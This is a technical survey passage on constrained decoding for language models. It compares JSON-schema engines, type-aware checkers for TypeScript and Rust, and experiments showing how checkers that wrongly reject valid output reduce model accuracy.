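XGrammar compiled almost every schema but often left a constraint unenforced. The others more often refused a schema, so the user at least knew there was no guarantee. The counts do not measure how often users would meet these faults, because a single failed case is enough to mark a feature as faulty, and some features are rare.

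Geng and colleagues also had a small Llama model write one output for each of several thousand schemas from real software. On a set of difficult schemas from GitHub, 13 per cent of its outputs were valid without constraints. The figure was 41 per cent with Guidance, 28 per cent with XGrammar and 3 per cent with Outlines, which often ran out of time. OpenAI's service accepted only 9 per cent of these schemas, but every output it returned for them was valid.

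Tests on finished outputs reveal wrong rejections only if somebody supplies the valid text that the engine should have allowed. A newer comparison examines the masks themselves. Picard, in *Comparing the Quality of Structured Generation Engines*, writes for .txt, a company that makes one of the three engines in the comparison, dotjson. The others are LLGuidance, which OpenAI adopted in 2025, and a later version of XGrammar. The test follows a known valid text for each of 5,047 schemas and looks for tokens on which the masks disagree:

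1. One engine allows a token that another blocks. For instance, a schema asks for a date, the text so far is `"2026`, and the token is `/`.
2. The engine that allowed the token continues until the text is complete, say with `"2026/05/26"`.
3. A validator checks the result. If it is valid, the engine that blocked the token made a false rejection. If it is invalid, as here, the engine that allowed the token made a false acceptance.

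| Engine | False rejections | False acceptances |
|---|---|---|
| dotjson 0.0.49 | 0 | 0 |
| LLGuidance 1.6.1 | 1,470,773 | 429 |
| XGrammar 0.1.32 | 90,877 | 3,417,108 |

These figures count tokens, and one faulty mask can contribute thousands of them. They are also lower bounds, because a mistake that all three engines share produces no disagreement, so the zeros for dotjson do not prove that it is exact. Picard also leaves out between 3.4 and 5.1 million disagreements per engine as deliberate departures from the standard, such as allowing only ordinary email addresses when the standard permits comments inside an address. Such a choice may suit users, but it still wrongly rejects output that the validator accepts. The maker of one of the engines decided which cases to leave out.

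Picard attributes a loss of accuracy to the false rejections. In a test of tool calling, Qwen3-14B was right in 78.2 per cent of cases without constraints, 80.2 per cent with dotjson, 75.8 per cent with XGrammar and 75.3 per cent with LLGuidance. LLGuidance had made 16 times as many false rejections as XGrammar but did only slightly worse, so the number of false rejections is a poor guide to how much accuracy is lost. Geng and colleagues found that none of the four engines reduced accuracy on three reasoning tasks, but those tasks required only an object with two fields as output.

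### When the grammar differs from the oracle

Even a checker that enforces its grammar perfectly can give wrong results if the grammar differs from what the oracle accepts. As with the two versions of Java described earlier, if the grammar accepts everything the oracle accepts and more, the filter is sound but can miss dead prefixes. A grammar narrower than the oracle can make the filter reject live prefixes. For example, an engine that compiles a schema but ignores one of its limits has a wider grammar than the validator.

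The Java grammar that Park and colleagues used leaves out generic types such as `List<T>`, which take other types as parameters. A checker can be exact for this grammar and still reject every Java program that uses generic types. A later section describes experiments with checkers that reject valid output, including one with a grammar for the configuration format TOML.

The lexer can also narrow the language the filter accepts. In `List<List<T>>`, the two closing brackets belong to different types, but a lexer that follows the longest-match rule reads them as `>>`, Java's right-shift operator. The parser then fails because it needs two separate brackets. Adding generic types to the grammar would not be enough for GreatGramma to accept this code. Park and colleagues suggest letting the lexer produce both readings, so that the parser can use the one that fits.

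An engine that accepts only the usual form of email address and also ignores a limit on the length of a list will reject some outputs that the validator accepts and accept others that the validator rejects, so the resulting filter is neither sound nor complete.

For some oracles, no grammar fits exactly. *Good-Enough Structured Generation* notes that real schemas often require checks that depend on context, which a context-free grammar cannot express. The paper tested a system that uses no grammar and instead gives validation failures back to the model as feedback. On 9,558 real schemas, this system reached 95 per cent coverage, while popular grammar-based engines reached as little as 50 per cent. It typically took an additional one to three seconds per schema.

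## Checking types and other program rules on unfinished code

A grammar check misses most compile errors. When Mündler and colleagues had six open models write TypeScript, on average 94 per cent of the compile errors were type errors and 6 per cent were syntax errors. To catch type errors, a filter has to keep track of what each name refers to and work out which types an unfinished expression can still take. This problem is undecidable in general, as explained earlier, so each of the three designs described here gives up soundness or completeness in some cases.

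### Type-constrained decoding

One test problem asks CodeLlama 34B, an older model from Meta, for a function that checks whether a text is a whole number. The model converted the text to a number named `num` and then wrote `parseInt(num`. Since `parseInt` expects a string, `num` cannot be the whole argument. The model continued with `, 10)`, which satisfies the grammar but doesn't compile. The continuation `.toString()` does compile.

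Mündler and colleagues catch such errors by reading the program with an automaton that can be in several states at once, one for each way of reading the text so far. Each state records the declared names and their types, the return type of the surrounding function and the type that the current expression must have. The automaton has what they call the prefix property, which means that every reachable state can lead to an accepting one if the right text follows. The filter therefore triggers exactly when no state is left after the automaton has read the prefix.

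A program could find the dead states of the small automata described earlier by searching backwards from the accepting states. This automaton creates its states as it reads and has no limit on their number, so its designers had to avoid dead states while building it. They started with automata for keywords, literals and declared names, and joined them in ways that preserve the prefix property. For example, one automaton can follow another as long as the second accepts at least one text. The automaton for a function body rejects the closing brace until every path through the body returns a value. This never creates a dead state, because the model can always add a `return` statement with a literal of the right type. In one test, DeepSeek Coder 33B wrote a loop to find the largest divisor of a number, then tried to close the function without returning a value for the case where the loop finds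 nothing. The automaton rejected the brace, and the model added `return 1`.

Expressions that must have a particular type are harder, because the model can keep extending them. The automaton handles them in three steps:

1. It lists the types that the expression can have once the model finishes the current name or literal. If `x` is a number and `xy` is a string, the text `x` can still become either.
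2. It searches a graph in which each node is a type and each edge is an operation. From a number, `.toString` leads to a function that returns a string, and calling that function leads to a string.
3. If the search reaches the required type, the automaton keeps the state. Otherwise it drops the state.

The prefix `parseInt(num` passes because the search finds that `.toString` can still turn `num` into a string. A comma after `num` would end the expression while it is still a number, which would leave the checker with no possible states.

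The graph can be infinite. Every value in TypeScript has a member `valueOf`, a function that returns the value itself. Functions are values too, so the search could continue forever through functions that return functions. It therefore skips a function type that is more deeply nested than both the current type and the required one, unless that function type leads to a basic type the search has not yet reached. From a number, it skips `valueOf`, which only leads back to a number, but follows `toString`, which leads to a string. This rule guarantees that the search ends, but it can also make the search miss a route that exists.

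As a filter, the design is complete but not sound. Any route the search reports can be followed, because the model can fill in any missing arguments with literals, so every prefix that passes is live. Mündler and colleagues proved this for a small typed language. For TypeScript they relied on about 400 unit tests and frequent comparisons with the official compiler.

Wrong rejections have three sources. One is the shortened search, and another is the part of TypeScript that the checker leaves out. The checker covers loops, arrays, maps, anonymous functions and many built-in members, but not user-defined classes or types, enums, most imports, or calls to functions that the program declares further down. The last omission affects the example above, `parseInt(number`, which Mündler and colleagues list among the errors their checker catches because nothing named `number` exists yet. TypeScript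 lets a program call a function before declaring it, so the model could still write `parseInt(numberToText(num))` and define `numberToText` later. The prefix is therefore live, and a sound filter would have to let it pass.

The third source is a deliberate restriction on the array method `reduce`, which combines the elements of a list by calling a function that receives the result so far. TypeScript often infers the type of that result, but if the starting value is an empty list, it infers a list that can never contain anything, and adding an element is then an error. Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google, made this mistake. The checker prevents it by requiring the model to write the type in every `reduce` call, so it also blocks calls that would have compiled without the type.

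The tests used HumanEval and MBPP, two collections of short programming problems with unit tests. Adding up the results for the six models gives these numbers of programs that failed to compile:

| Problems | No constraint | If every syntax error were repaired | Type constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 292 | 259 | 94 |
| MBPP | 248 | 233 | 117 |

The type constraint removed well over half of the compilation failures on HumanEval and about half on MBPP, while even a perfect grammar mask would have removed few. The share of programs that passed their unit tests rose by only 3.5 per cent in relative terms, because about 92 per cent of the HumanEval programs already compiled without the constraint. When the models had to repair programs that did not compile, the share that passed rose by 37 per cent.

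These figures are weak evidence about wrong rejections. Mündler and colleagues kept every program that compiled without the constraint and used the checker only to regenerate those that failed, in order to imitate a checker that supports all of TypeScript. The checker therefore could not spoil a program that the model would have got right without it. This limitation matters for the later replication by Biagiola and colleagues.

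Many of the remaining failures were programs that the model never finished writing. For example, CodeLlama 34B started to write a call to `.sort` on a number, which has no such member. The checker blocked the call, so the model wrote `.toString` instead, then added one string operation after another until it ran out of tokens. Every prefix could still have become a valid program, so even an exact filter would not have stopped the model.

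The checker tests only the tokens that the model draws, instead of computing a token mask. With Gemma 2 2B, the first token drawn passed 99.4 per cent of the time. Testing the whole vocabulary at each step was so slow that every problem exceeded a five-minute limit. Testing only the drawn tokens raised the median time per problem by an average of 39 per cent on HumanEval and 52 per cent on MBPP.

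### Pruning the set of possible programs

The type rules in this automaton are tied to how it reads characters, so a different rule would need a different automaton. *ChopChop*, the system by Nagy and colleagues that supplied the odd-sum example, separates the rules from the reading of characters. Its user provides a grammar and one or more pruners, functions that remove forbidden programs from a set. The pruners work on syntax trees, which show how the parts of a program fit together. In the tree for `1+2+3`, for example, one sum contains another.

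*ChopChop* treats a prefix as the set of all syntax trees that it can still become. For the odd sums, it checks `1+2` as follows:

1. The lexer lists the ways to read the text. The 2 is either a finished number or the beginning of a longer one.
2. The parser builds the set of trees for each reading. The combined set contains `1+2`, every sum of 1 and a longer number that starts with 2, and every longer sum that begins in one of these ways.
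3. The first pruner removes every tree that contains an even number. `1+2` goes, but the numbers that start with 2 and end in an odd digit stay.
4. The second pruner removes every tree with an odd total. It keeps a sum if both of its parts are even or both are odd.
5. A final test checks whether any tree is left. `1+21` is, so the prefix passes.

After `1+2+`, the lexer can read the text in only one way, and every tree contains the finished number 2. The first pruner removes all of these trees, so the filter triggers.

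The sets are usually infinite, so *ChopChop* stores each one as a finite description that can refer to itself. For example, the set of all sums consists of every number and of every member of the set followed by a plus sign and a number. These references complicate the final test for emptiness, because whether a set is empty may depend on whether the same set is empty. *ChopChop* therefore uses the same kind of marking procedure as the test for empty grammars described earlier. A set that refers only to itself is never marked, so it correctly counts as empty, because no finite tree belongs to it.

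Often a pruner can only approximate its rule. Write T for the set of trees that a prefix can become, V for the valid trees and P(T) for what the pruner leaves. The prefix is dead exactly when T ∩ V is empty, and the filter triggers when P(T) is empty. The direction of the approximation decides which property survives:

- If the pruner keeps every valid tree and perhaps some invalid ones, then P(T) ⊇ T ∩ V. It can be empty only if the prefix is dead, so the filter is sound but may miss dead prefixes.
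- If the pruner removes every invalid tree and perhaps some valid ones, then P(T) ⊆ T ∩ V. It is always empty for a dead prefix, so the filter is complete but may reject live ones.

For TypeScript, Nagy and colleagues chose the first kind. An exact pruner was impossible because no finite description of the sort *ChopChop* uses can represent exactly the set of well-typed programs. Their pruner takes the declared names and a required type, and passes suitable requirements down to the parts of each tree. For instance, if a number is required, it removes `false`, keeps `x + 6`, and requires `x` to be a number too.

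Function calls are difficult to check because a function and its argument can have infinitely many matching pairs of types. The pruner therefore does not check the argument until the function is complete. This misses almost nothing, since a model writes the function's name before its argument. The pruner also tracks types only to a nesting depth of three, so it can miss errors in more deeply nested types, but Nagy and colleagues found no such types in the programs the models wrote.

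This makes the filter sound for the part of TypeScript that its grammar covers, with rare misses. But the grammar covers much less than the checker by Mündler and colleagues. It includes numbers, booleans, variables, branches, loops and named functions, but not arrays, strings or anonymous functions. The filter therefore also rejects many prefixes that are live under the TypeScript compiler's rules.

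The test used the 72 of 809 MBPP problems that can be solved in this fragment, and the models were prompted to stay within it. Each of three small models attempted every problem once at each of five temperatures. Higher temperatures make a model's choices more random. The table shows how many of each model's 360 programs compiled.

| Method | DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | CodeLlama 7B | CodeLlama 13B |
|---|---|---|---|
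| No constraint | 214 | 308 | 259 |
| *ChopChop*, grammar only | 126 | 289 | 236 |
| *ChopChop*, grammar and types | 274 | 339 | 319 |
| Mündler and colleagues | 337 | 351 | 347 |

With the grammar alone, all three models did worse than with no constraint. Nagy and colleagues attribute this to the grammar covering only a small fragment of the language, which blocked programs that would have compiled. Adding the type pruner more than made up for the loss. The checker by Mündler and colleagues did better still, especially at the highest temperature, where DeepSeek-Coder produced 67 programs that compiled, compared with 28 for *ChopChop*. At that setting, the models tended to use features outside the fragment despite the prompt. The checker wrongly rejects some prefixes even within its own fragment, which *ChopChop* almost never does, but it did better because it covers much more of the language.

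Nagy and colleagues also used *ChopChop* to check a rule unrelated to types. A model had to rewrite a formula in a small invented language, for instance by naming repeated parts, without changing its meaning. The pruner starts from the original formula and applies rules such as x + y → y + x, up to a fixed limit. It stores the results in an e-graph, a data structure that holds large sets of equivalent formulas compactly, and keeps only programs that the e-graph contains. Nagy and colleagues describe the check as sound and complete when the oracle is membership in the e-graph. This oracle is stricter than real equivalence, but among 600 outputs generated without the pruner, they found only eight that could count as equivalent although the rules did not prove it.

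Without constraints, the three models together produced no correct answers in 150 attempts, partly because they added explanations to the code. With the pruner, they produced 118. With a grammar instead, they again produced none. CodeLlama 7B began its answer with "Here is an equivalent refactored version", which the grammar accepted as a series of function calls. The pruner rejects such text because none of these words is a name in the original formula. When the prompt told the models to mark where the code began and ended, they produced 26 correct answers without constraints and 124 with the pruner.

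One of the TypeScript failures shows a limit of checking one token at a time. CodeLlama 7B declared a variable as constant and tried to change it several lines later. The declaration was not an error when the model wrote it, so a sound filter had to accept it. By the time the filter could reject the code, the loop depended on changing that variable. *ChopChop* went back only one token after each rejection in these tests, so it could not undo the declaration. According to Nagy and colleagues, models in this position often fill the rest of the answer with blank space or comments, or write nested arithmetic until time runs out.

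The check added between 49 and 564 milliseconds per token, depending on the model, task and temperature. CodeLlama 13B took 81 milliseconds per token on the same hardware without constraints.

### Giving unfinished code to an ordinary compiler

Both of these designs reimplement typing rules that a compiler already contains. Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues instead turn the unfinished program into a complete one and give it to the compiler, a method they call generative compilation. A tool called a *sealor* completes the program. It keeps the finished code, removes or simplifies the piece the model is still writing, and adds placeholders and closing brackets.

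In the Rust example from earlier, the model uses `tag` after deleting the part of the message that it refers to. Once the model has written the dot after `tag`, the sealor changes the text as follows:

| Written by the model | In the sealed program | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| `let tag = &msg[..HEADER_SIZE];` | unchanged | The statement is complete. |
| `msg.drain(..HEADER_SIZE);` | unchanged | The statement is complete. |
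| `let prio = tag.` | `&tag;` | The name after the dot is missing, but any continuation has to use `tag`. |
| nothing yet | `hole_val()` and a closing brace | The function must return a string and end. |

The placeholder `hole_val()` stands for a value of whatever type the context requires, so it causes no type error of its own. The compiler rejects the sealed program because `tag` still refers to the message after the deletion. The tool then maps the error's positions back to the model's own text. The model receives its unfinished code and the error, but never the sealed version. It then starts again and makes `tag` a copy, as described earlier.

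Without the dot, the prefix would still be live. In the simplified version of Rust used for the proofs, the sealor replaces an unfinished name with an empty value, so the compiler reports no error.

Loops need a different placeholder. In Rust, moving a value out of a variable leaves the variable unusable until the program assigns a new value. If the body of a loop moves a value out and doesn't replace it, the compiler rejects the program, because the second iteration would try to move a value that is no longer there. But if the body is unfinished, the model may still replace the value. The sealor therefore ends the body with a command that stops the program, so there is no second iteration and the compiler doesn't report this error.

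Later code can fix some errors, such as a call to a function that the program has not defined yet. While the model is writing, the tool hides only these errors. Once the model generates the end marker, the tool reports all remaining errors. Type-constrained decoding instead rejects the unknown name at once.

#### Which errors the design accepts

Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues want the filter to be sound everywhere, and they accept that it will miss some dead prefixes. A wrong rejection does additional harm here because the model also receives an error message about an error that doesn't exist. After a miss, a later check or the final compilation can still catch the error, and the model can then revise anything it has written.

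They proved in Lean that this works for Featherweight Rust, a small model of the language that covers copying, moving and borrowing values but has no branches or loops. Write S(s) for the sealed version of a prefix s. The two main results are:

some continuation of s is well typed ⇒ S(s) is well typed, for every s

S(s) is well typed ⇒ some continuation of s is well typed, if s ends just after a complete statement in an open block

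The first result is that the filter is sound, meaning that if the compiler rejects S(s), then s has no valid continuation. The proof goes through each kind of unfinished code and shows that the sealor keeps only parts that every valid continuation must also contain. The second result is that the filter is complete, and therefore exact, at the end of each statement. This is much easier to prove because the sealor only adds empty values and a closing brace at such a point, so the sealed program is itself a continuation of the prefix.

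The filter can miss errors in the middle of a statement. Suppose the model has written part of the name of a variable to be copied, and every variable that the name could become has already lost its value. The prefix is dead, but the sealor removes the unfinished name and the compiler accepts the rest. The filter catches the error once the statement is complete.

For real Rust, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues argue informally, one language feature at a time, that the sealor never causes a wrong rejection. They did not prove this in Lean, because a proof would rely on a formal description of Rust that might differ from what the compiler does. They test the tool with 329 automated tests. Their proofs cover only the verdict, not the error message, which could in principle point to the wrong place.

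#### Tests on seven models

During the tests, the compiler ran alongside the model. Whenever the compiler finished a check, it started another on the newest version of the text, so the model never had to wait. After a rejection, the model began again with its partial code and the error message in the prompt. The aim is to produce one working program rather than a faithful sample. The early rejection described before repeats the same prompt, but here the prompt changes with each attempt, so the proof that early rejection preserves the model's distribution does not apply, even if the filter is sound.

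The models had two kinds of task. The first was to translate C libraries into Rust, one file at a time. Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues used 20 libraries from a benchmark of 100, leaving out about 80 that GPT-5.3 Codex and Claude Opus 4.8 could already translate without help. The second was to complete 30 small programs that rely on recently changed library functions, which the models were unlikely to know from training. Each model attempted every task twice.

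The comparison method let the model finish, compiled the result and returned any errors. It could do this up to 20 times for the translations and 15 times for the other task. Generative compilation had the same total number of attempts, but could use the first ten to interrupt the model while it was writing. In each cell of the table, the first percentage is for the comparison method and the second is for generative compilation.

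| Model | Translation: fails to compile | Translation: passes tests | Changed libraries: fails to compile | Changed libraries: passes tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 7.5 → 2.6 | 61.0 → 62.3 | 6.7 → 0.0 | 85.0 → 86.7 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 3.9 → 1.8 | 61.0 → 61.8 | 13.3 → 3.3 | 75.0 → 80.0 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14.0 → 10.5 | 50.4 → 52.2 | 16.7 → 13.3 | 78.3 → 80.0 |
| Kimi K2.7 Code | 38.6 → 11.0 | 39.9 → 53.9 | 13.3 → 3.3 | 76.7 → 83.3 |
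| GLM 5.2 | 17.1 → 15.4 | 51.3 → 50.4 | 45.0 → 16.7 | 53.3 → 71.7 |
| Qwen 3.5 397B | 13.2 → 12.7 | 54.8 → 53.1 | 21.7 → 15.0 | 68.3 → 71.7 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 36.0 → 35.1 | 30.3 → 33.3 | 43.3 → 43.3 | 48.3 → 41.7 |

Without feedback, an average of 65.9 per cent of outputs failed to compile. Feedback after completion reduced this to 20.7 per cent, and generative compilation reduced it to 13.1 per cent. Most of the improvement therefore came from having compiler feedback at all, and a smaller part from giving it early. Generative compilation had fewer compile failures in 13 of the 14 comparisons, nine of them statistically significant, and more programs that passed their tests in 11. Some of the differences amount to only a few programs. For Claude Opus 4.8, the drop from 6.7 per cent to zero is four of 60 outputs (30 tasks with two attempts each).

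The smallest model, Qwen 3.5 9B, gained the least. It often repeated the same faulty beginning after a rejection, and it used up all ten early restarts in 40.9 per cent of its tasks, compared with 2.1 per cent for GPT-5.3 Codex. Its average time per translation still fell from 879 to 357 seconds, because it no longer finished files that could not compile.

To measure how late the filter reacts, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues replayed 961 faulty files to it at the speed of a typical model. They compared the point where it triggered with the first error that the compiler reports for the finished file. The median delay was three lines, compared with 14 when checking only completed functions and 89 when waiting for the end of the file.

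The average delay was 27.7 lines, much longer than the median, largely because a sound filter cannot reject code that could still become valid. In the slowest quarter of cases, 90.5 per cent of the errors involved a name, import, function or method that did not exist but that the model might still have defined. Rejecting unknown names at once would have caught these errors much earlier, but it would also have stopped every program that defines its functions after using them.

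Early messages were also shorter, listing 5.5 separate errors on average, compared with 13.8 for messages about finished files, where one mistake often causes many others.

### Implementation effort and access to the model

The three designs differ in how much of a language someone has to implement again and in what they need from the model.

| | Type-constrained decoding | *ChopChop* | Generative compilation |
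|---|---|---|---|
| Language tested | large part of TypeScript | small part of TypeScript, and formulas | Rust |
| Rejects live prefixes | yes | yes, outside its fragment | no, by proof for Featherweight Rust and by informal argument for Rust |
| Passes dead prefixes | no, by proof for a small language | rarely | yes, mostly within statements or when a definition may follow |
| What someone has to write | 11,249 lines of Python | a grammar and pruners | about 5,000 lines of Rust and 3,000 of Python |
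| Access to the model | next-token probabilities | next-token probabilities | the text as it appears |

The official TypeScript compiler has more than 427,000 lines, which is why Mündler and colleagues covered only part of the language. *ChopChop* reduces the work for each new rule because its lexer, parser and emptiness test stay the same, but someone still has to write the typing rules as pruners. The sealor relies on a compiler front end of about 600,000 lines for type checking, so it needs only rules for closing each kind of unfinished code. Those rules are specific to Rust, and another language would need its own.

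The first two designs block single tokens, so they need the model's probabilities to draw a replacement. Companies that offer their models only as an online service usually return just the chosen tokens, though they could build a checker into their own systems, as some have done for JSON. Generative compilation only has to read the text as it arrives and send a new prompt, so Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues were able to test it on Claude, GPT and Gemini.

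Their checker could not simply replace a token mask, because it misses some dead prefixes and a decoder that never goes back cannot recover from a miss. The checker by Mündler and colleagues avoids this problem because it passes only live prefixes. However, it also rejects some live prefixes, and these errors would be more harmful in a system that restarts. The model would have to abandon a live prefix and read an error message about a function it was about to define.

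## Experiments with checkers that reject valid output

The TypeScript checker by Mündler and colleagues rejects some prefixes that could still become valid programs. Their experiments could not measure the harm from these wrong rejections, because they used the checker only to regenerate programs that had failed to compile without it. Biagiola and colleagues ran the same checker from the first token of every program and found that it lowered the share of correct solutions. They call it an "incomplete constrainer", their term for an unsound filter.

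### The TypeScript replication

Biagiola and colleagues used the same six models, which have between 2 and 34 billion parameters. Each model attempted the 159 HumanEval problems ten times with the checker and ten times without it at each of three temperatures (0.1, 0.5 and 1.0). The weakest and strongest models also attempted 390 MBPP problems in the same way, for a total of about 104,000 programs. Models had 300 seconds and 1,000 tokens for each program, and a solution counted as correct if it passed all its unit tests.

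The table gives the HumanEval results at temperature 0.1, in per cent. In each pair, the first figure is without the checker and the second is with it. The last column shows how often a model with the checker ran out of time or tokens. Without the checker, this happened in at most 0.1 per cent of cases.

| Model | Correct | Compiles | Over the limit with the checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 35.7 → 32.0 | 91.8 → 90.7 | 6.4 |
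| Gemma 2 9B | 58.4 → 50.5 | 92.6 → 92.7 | 7.6 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4 → 67.6 | 98.3 → 94.6 | 4.8 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 82.3 → 72.3 | 98.1 → 90.9 | 3.5 |
| DeepSeek Coder 33B | 74.8 → 68.0 | 98.3 → 95.6 | 6.0 |
| CodeLlama 34B | 50.3 → 46.5 | 92.6 → 94.9 | 4.4 |

The models solved more problems without the checker in all 24 combinations of model, benchmark and temperature. The difference was statistically significant in all but two of them, Gemma 2 2B and CodeLlama 34B on HumanEval at temperature 1.0.

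Only 1.9 per cent of Qwen2.5 32B's programs failed to compile without a checker, so a perfect checker could have added at most 1.9 percentage points of correct solutions. This checker reduced correct solutions by 10 points. Most of the loss, 7.2 points, came from programs that no longer compiled. The rest came from programs that compiled but failed their tests, which rose from 15.8 to 18.6 per cent.

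Wrong rejections caused only part of the loss, because the checker also crashed on some programs. Biagiola and colleagues mention crashes in about 3 per cent of this model's HumanEval programs when they explain a later improvement. A checker with the same gaps in coverage but fewer bugs would have done somewhat better.

The original study and the replication are directly comparable for Qwen2.5 32B on HumanEval at temperature 1.0, where both used the same time and token limits. Mündler and colleagues, in the original study, reported an increase from 79.6 to 81.8 per cent correct, while Biagiola and colleagues found a decrease from 81.5 to 74.7. The original study used the checker only for second attempts, so wrong rejections could not lower the result. It also did not compare second attempts with and without the checker, and those without it might have fixed some of the same programs.

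### How one blocked name spoils a program

HumanEval problem 107 asks for the number of even and odd palindromes up to a given number. One solution written without the checker loops over the numbers and calls `isPalindrome(i)`, then defines `isPalindrome` below the main function. The program compiles, but the checker does not support calls to functions defined later in the text, so it rejects this solution as soon as the name `isPalindrome` continues past `is`.

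With the checker on, the model cannot take back the `is` it has already written, so it has to continue with a name that exists. It writes `isNaN`, a built-in function that tests whether a value is not a number. It then tries to put the palindrome test in a new function, `isN`, which the program never calls. The program compiles but gives wrong answers. In other cases the same rejection makes the model repeat a token or phrase until it reaches a limit.

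Biagiola and colleagues ran the checker on all 4,231 HumanEval programs that Gemma 2 2B had written without it and that the TypeScript compiler accepted. The checker rejected 982 of them, or 23 per cent. Because all the programs compile, every rejection was wrong.

The rejections were concentrated on certain problems. At temperature 0.1, the checker rejected all ten of Gemma 2 2B's solutions to 37 HumanEval problems, and all ten of Qwen2.5 32B's solutions to 40 problems. About 98 per cent of Qwen2.5 32B's solutions compiled, so nearly all of its rejected solutions must have been valid TypeScript. The checker therefore ruled out this model's usual way of writing the answer for a quarter of the problems.

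Biagiola and colleagues also measured how unusual the resulting programs were for the model, using the average negative log-likelihood per token:

−(1/n) × [log P(a₁) + log P(a₂ | a₁) + … + log P(aₙ | a₁…aₙ₋₁)]

A higher value means that the model would have been less likely to write the program by itself. At temperature 0.1, the value was significantly higher with the checker on 22 per cent of problems and significantly lower on 2 per cent. Programs that ran over a limit had the highest values. On problems that Gemma 2 2B solved both with and without the checker, the values were almost identical.

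These measurements fit the explanation but do not prove it, because an exact checker would also raise the value whenever it blocked a mistake the model was likely to make. The 982 rejected programs are stronger evidence, since they show directly that the checker rejects much of the model's correct output.

### Training the model to satisfy the checker

When a checker cannot accept a model's output, one option is to train the model to write in a form that the checker can accept. Biagiola and colleagues did this with Gemma 2 2B and Qwen2.5 32B, training each on the problems for which the checker had accepted none of the model's ten solutions. The model wrote eight solutions at a time and received a reward of 1 for each one the checker accepted and 0 for the others. The reward did not depend on whether the solution was correct.

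In training, the models learned to avoid what the checker rejects. With the checker switched off, the share of their solutions that it would have accepted rose from 72 to 92 per cent on HumanEval and from 73 to 88 per cent on MBPP. The table shows the share of correct solutions before and after training, at temperature 0.1.

| Model and benchmark | With the checker | Without the checker |
|---|---|---|
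| Gemma 2 2B, HumanEval | 32.0 → 32.1 | 35.7 → 32.8 |
| Gemma 2 2B, MBPP | 44.9 → 46.6 | 50.4 → 48.5 |
| Qwen2.5 32B, HumanEval | 72.3 → 77.6 | 82.3 → 82.0 |
| Qwen2.5 32B, MBPP | 70.1 → 76.3 | 79.5 → 80.1 |

After training, Qwen2.5 32B recovered more than half of the performance it had lost with the checker. For Gemma 2 2B on HumanEval, the gap between results with and without the checker closed almost entirely because the model got worse without it. Biagiola and colleagues attribute this to the reward, which favours programs with correct types even if they solve the wrong problem. In all four rows, the trained model with the checker still solved fewer problems than the untrained model without it.

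Training made more programs compile. For Gemma 2 2B on HumanEval, the share that compiled rose from 90.7 to 99.0 per cent with the checker and from 91.8 to 97.9 per cent without it, so most of the benefit didn't require the checker during generation. The training problems came from the two benchmarks used for the final test, so the improvement on unfamiliar problems may be smaller.

### TOML grammars with one feature removed

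The TypeScript checker has many gaps at once, so the replication cannot show which of them matter. Biagiola and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment with TOML, a format for configuration files used by build tools such as Rust's Cargo. In TOML, the line `port = 80` gives the key `port` the value 80, and the spaces around the equals sign are optional.

They began with a grammar that accepts every valid TOML document. It also accepts some invalid ones, because it cannot detect conflicting keys, for example when a document defines the same key twice. As a filter, this grammar is sound but misses some dead prefixes. They then made four unsound versions by forbidding one feature in each:

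- comments
- dotted keys, such as `a.b.c = 1`
- the optional space before an equals sign
- all optional spaces

A model can still express the required data under each of these changes. For instance, it can write `a.b.c = 1` as `a={b={c=1}}`, and it can always leave out a comment or an optional space.

The models wrote TOML documents for 100 tasks adapted from a JSON benchmark, each with a schema and instructions. The third model was Qwen3-Coder-Next, with 80 billion parameters. Each model attempted every task ten times at temperature 0.1, with a limit of 512 tokens and 60 seconds per attempt. Each cell in the table gives the percentage of outputs that exactly matched the reference document, then the percentage that ran out of time or tokens.

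| Grammar | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen2.5 32B | Qwen3-Coder-Next 80B |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 31.3 / 0.0 | 40.3 / 0.0 | 62.5 / 8.3 |
| full TOML | 48.1 / 8.9 | 41.3 / 0.0 | 62.5 / 8.3 |
| no comments | 48.1 / 9.6 | 41.3 / 0.5 | 62.5 / 8.3 |
| no dotted keys | 48.8 / 9.6 | 41.3 / 0.0 | 63.0 / 5.7 |
| no space before `=` | 28.6 / 62.5 | 39.7 / 0.0 | 1.9 / 97.1 |
| no optional spaces | 33.9 / 7.2 | 29.2 / 0.0 | 15.7 / 73.8 |

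The full grammar helped the smallest model, Gemma 2 2B, most. About 41 per cent of its documents were invalid without the grammar. With it, the model matched more reference documents than Qwen2.5 32B, which is 16 times larger. The 80B model made almost no syntax errors, and the full grammar neither helped nor harmed it.

Forbidding comments or dotted keys made no difference, but forbidding a single optional space almost completely stopped the largest model from producing usable output. Only 2.9 per cent of its outputs were valid, though about two thirds of those matched the reference, roughly the same proportion as without a grammar. Nearly all of the failures were unfinished documents, and the 60-second limit accounted for 86.5 of the 97.1 per cent of outputs that failed. The fall in matching outputs from 62.5 to 1.9 per cent therefore depends partly on that limit.

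When the grammar forbade all optional spaces, Qwen2.5 32B finished every document and about 91 per cent were valid, but exact matches fell from 41.3 to 29.2 per cent. Someone monitoring only validity and time limits would have missed this drop.

The number of documents a grammar rejects is a poor guide to the harm it does. The ban on all optional spaces rejects every document that the ban on spaces before the equals sign rejects, and many others, yet both Gemma 2 2B and the 80B model did better under the wider ban. Biagiola and colleagues conclude that spacing is meaningful to models even where it has no meaning in the language. A likely reason is that many vocabularies contain a space followed by an equals sign as one token. If the grammar forbids that token, a model that almost always writes it after a key has to use one it rarely writes there, and then continue from unfamiliar text.

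*Lost in Space* (2025) gives independent evidence that such details matter. It tested four model families on four language tasks, using grammars that people would see as equivalent. Performance improved by 5 to 10 per cent when the instructions specified tokens with a leading space.

These results also help explain why studies disagree about whether constrained decoding makes models less accurate. *Constrained Decoding* (2026) argues that it does no harm if the prompt and the expected output format stay the same, and reports gains of up to 17.4 per cent under those conditions. The full TOML grammar meets these conditions, and no model did worse with it. The grammars without spaces do not, because they enforced a narrower format than the ordinary TOML the prompt asked for.

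### Which error to remove first

Despite these results, Biagiola and colleagues advise designers to first make sure that a checker permits no invalid programs (completeness, in filter terms). They argue that this guarantee is the reason for using constrained decoding at all. They recommend then reducing wrong rejections (soundness) by training the model or by making the checker cover more of the language.

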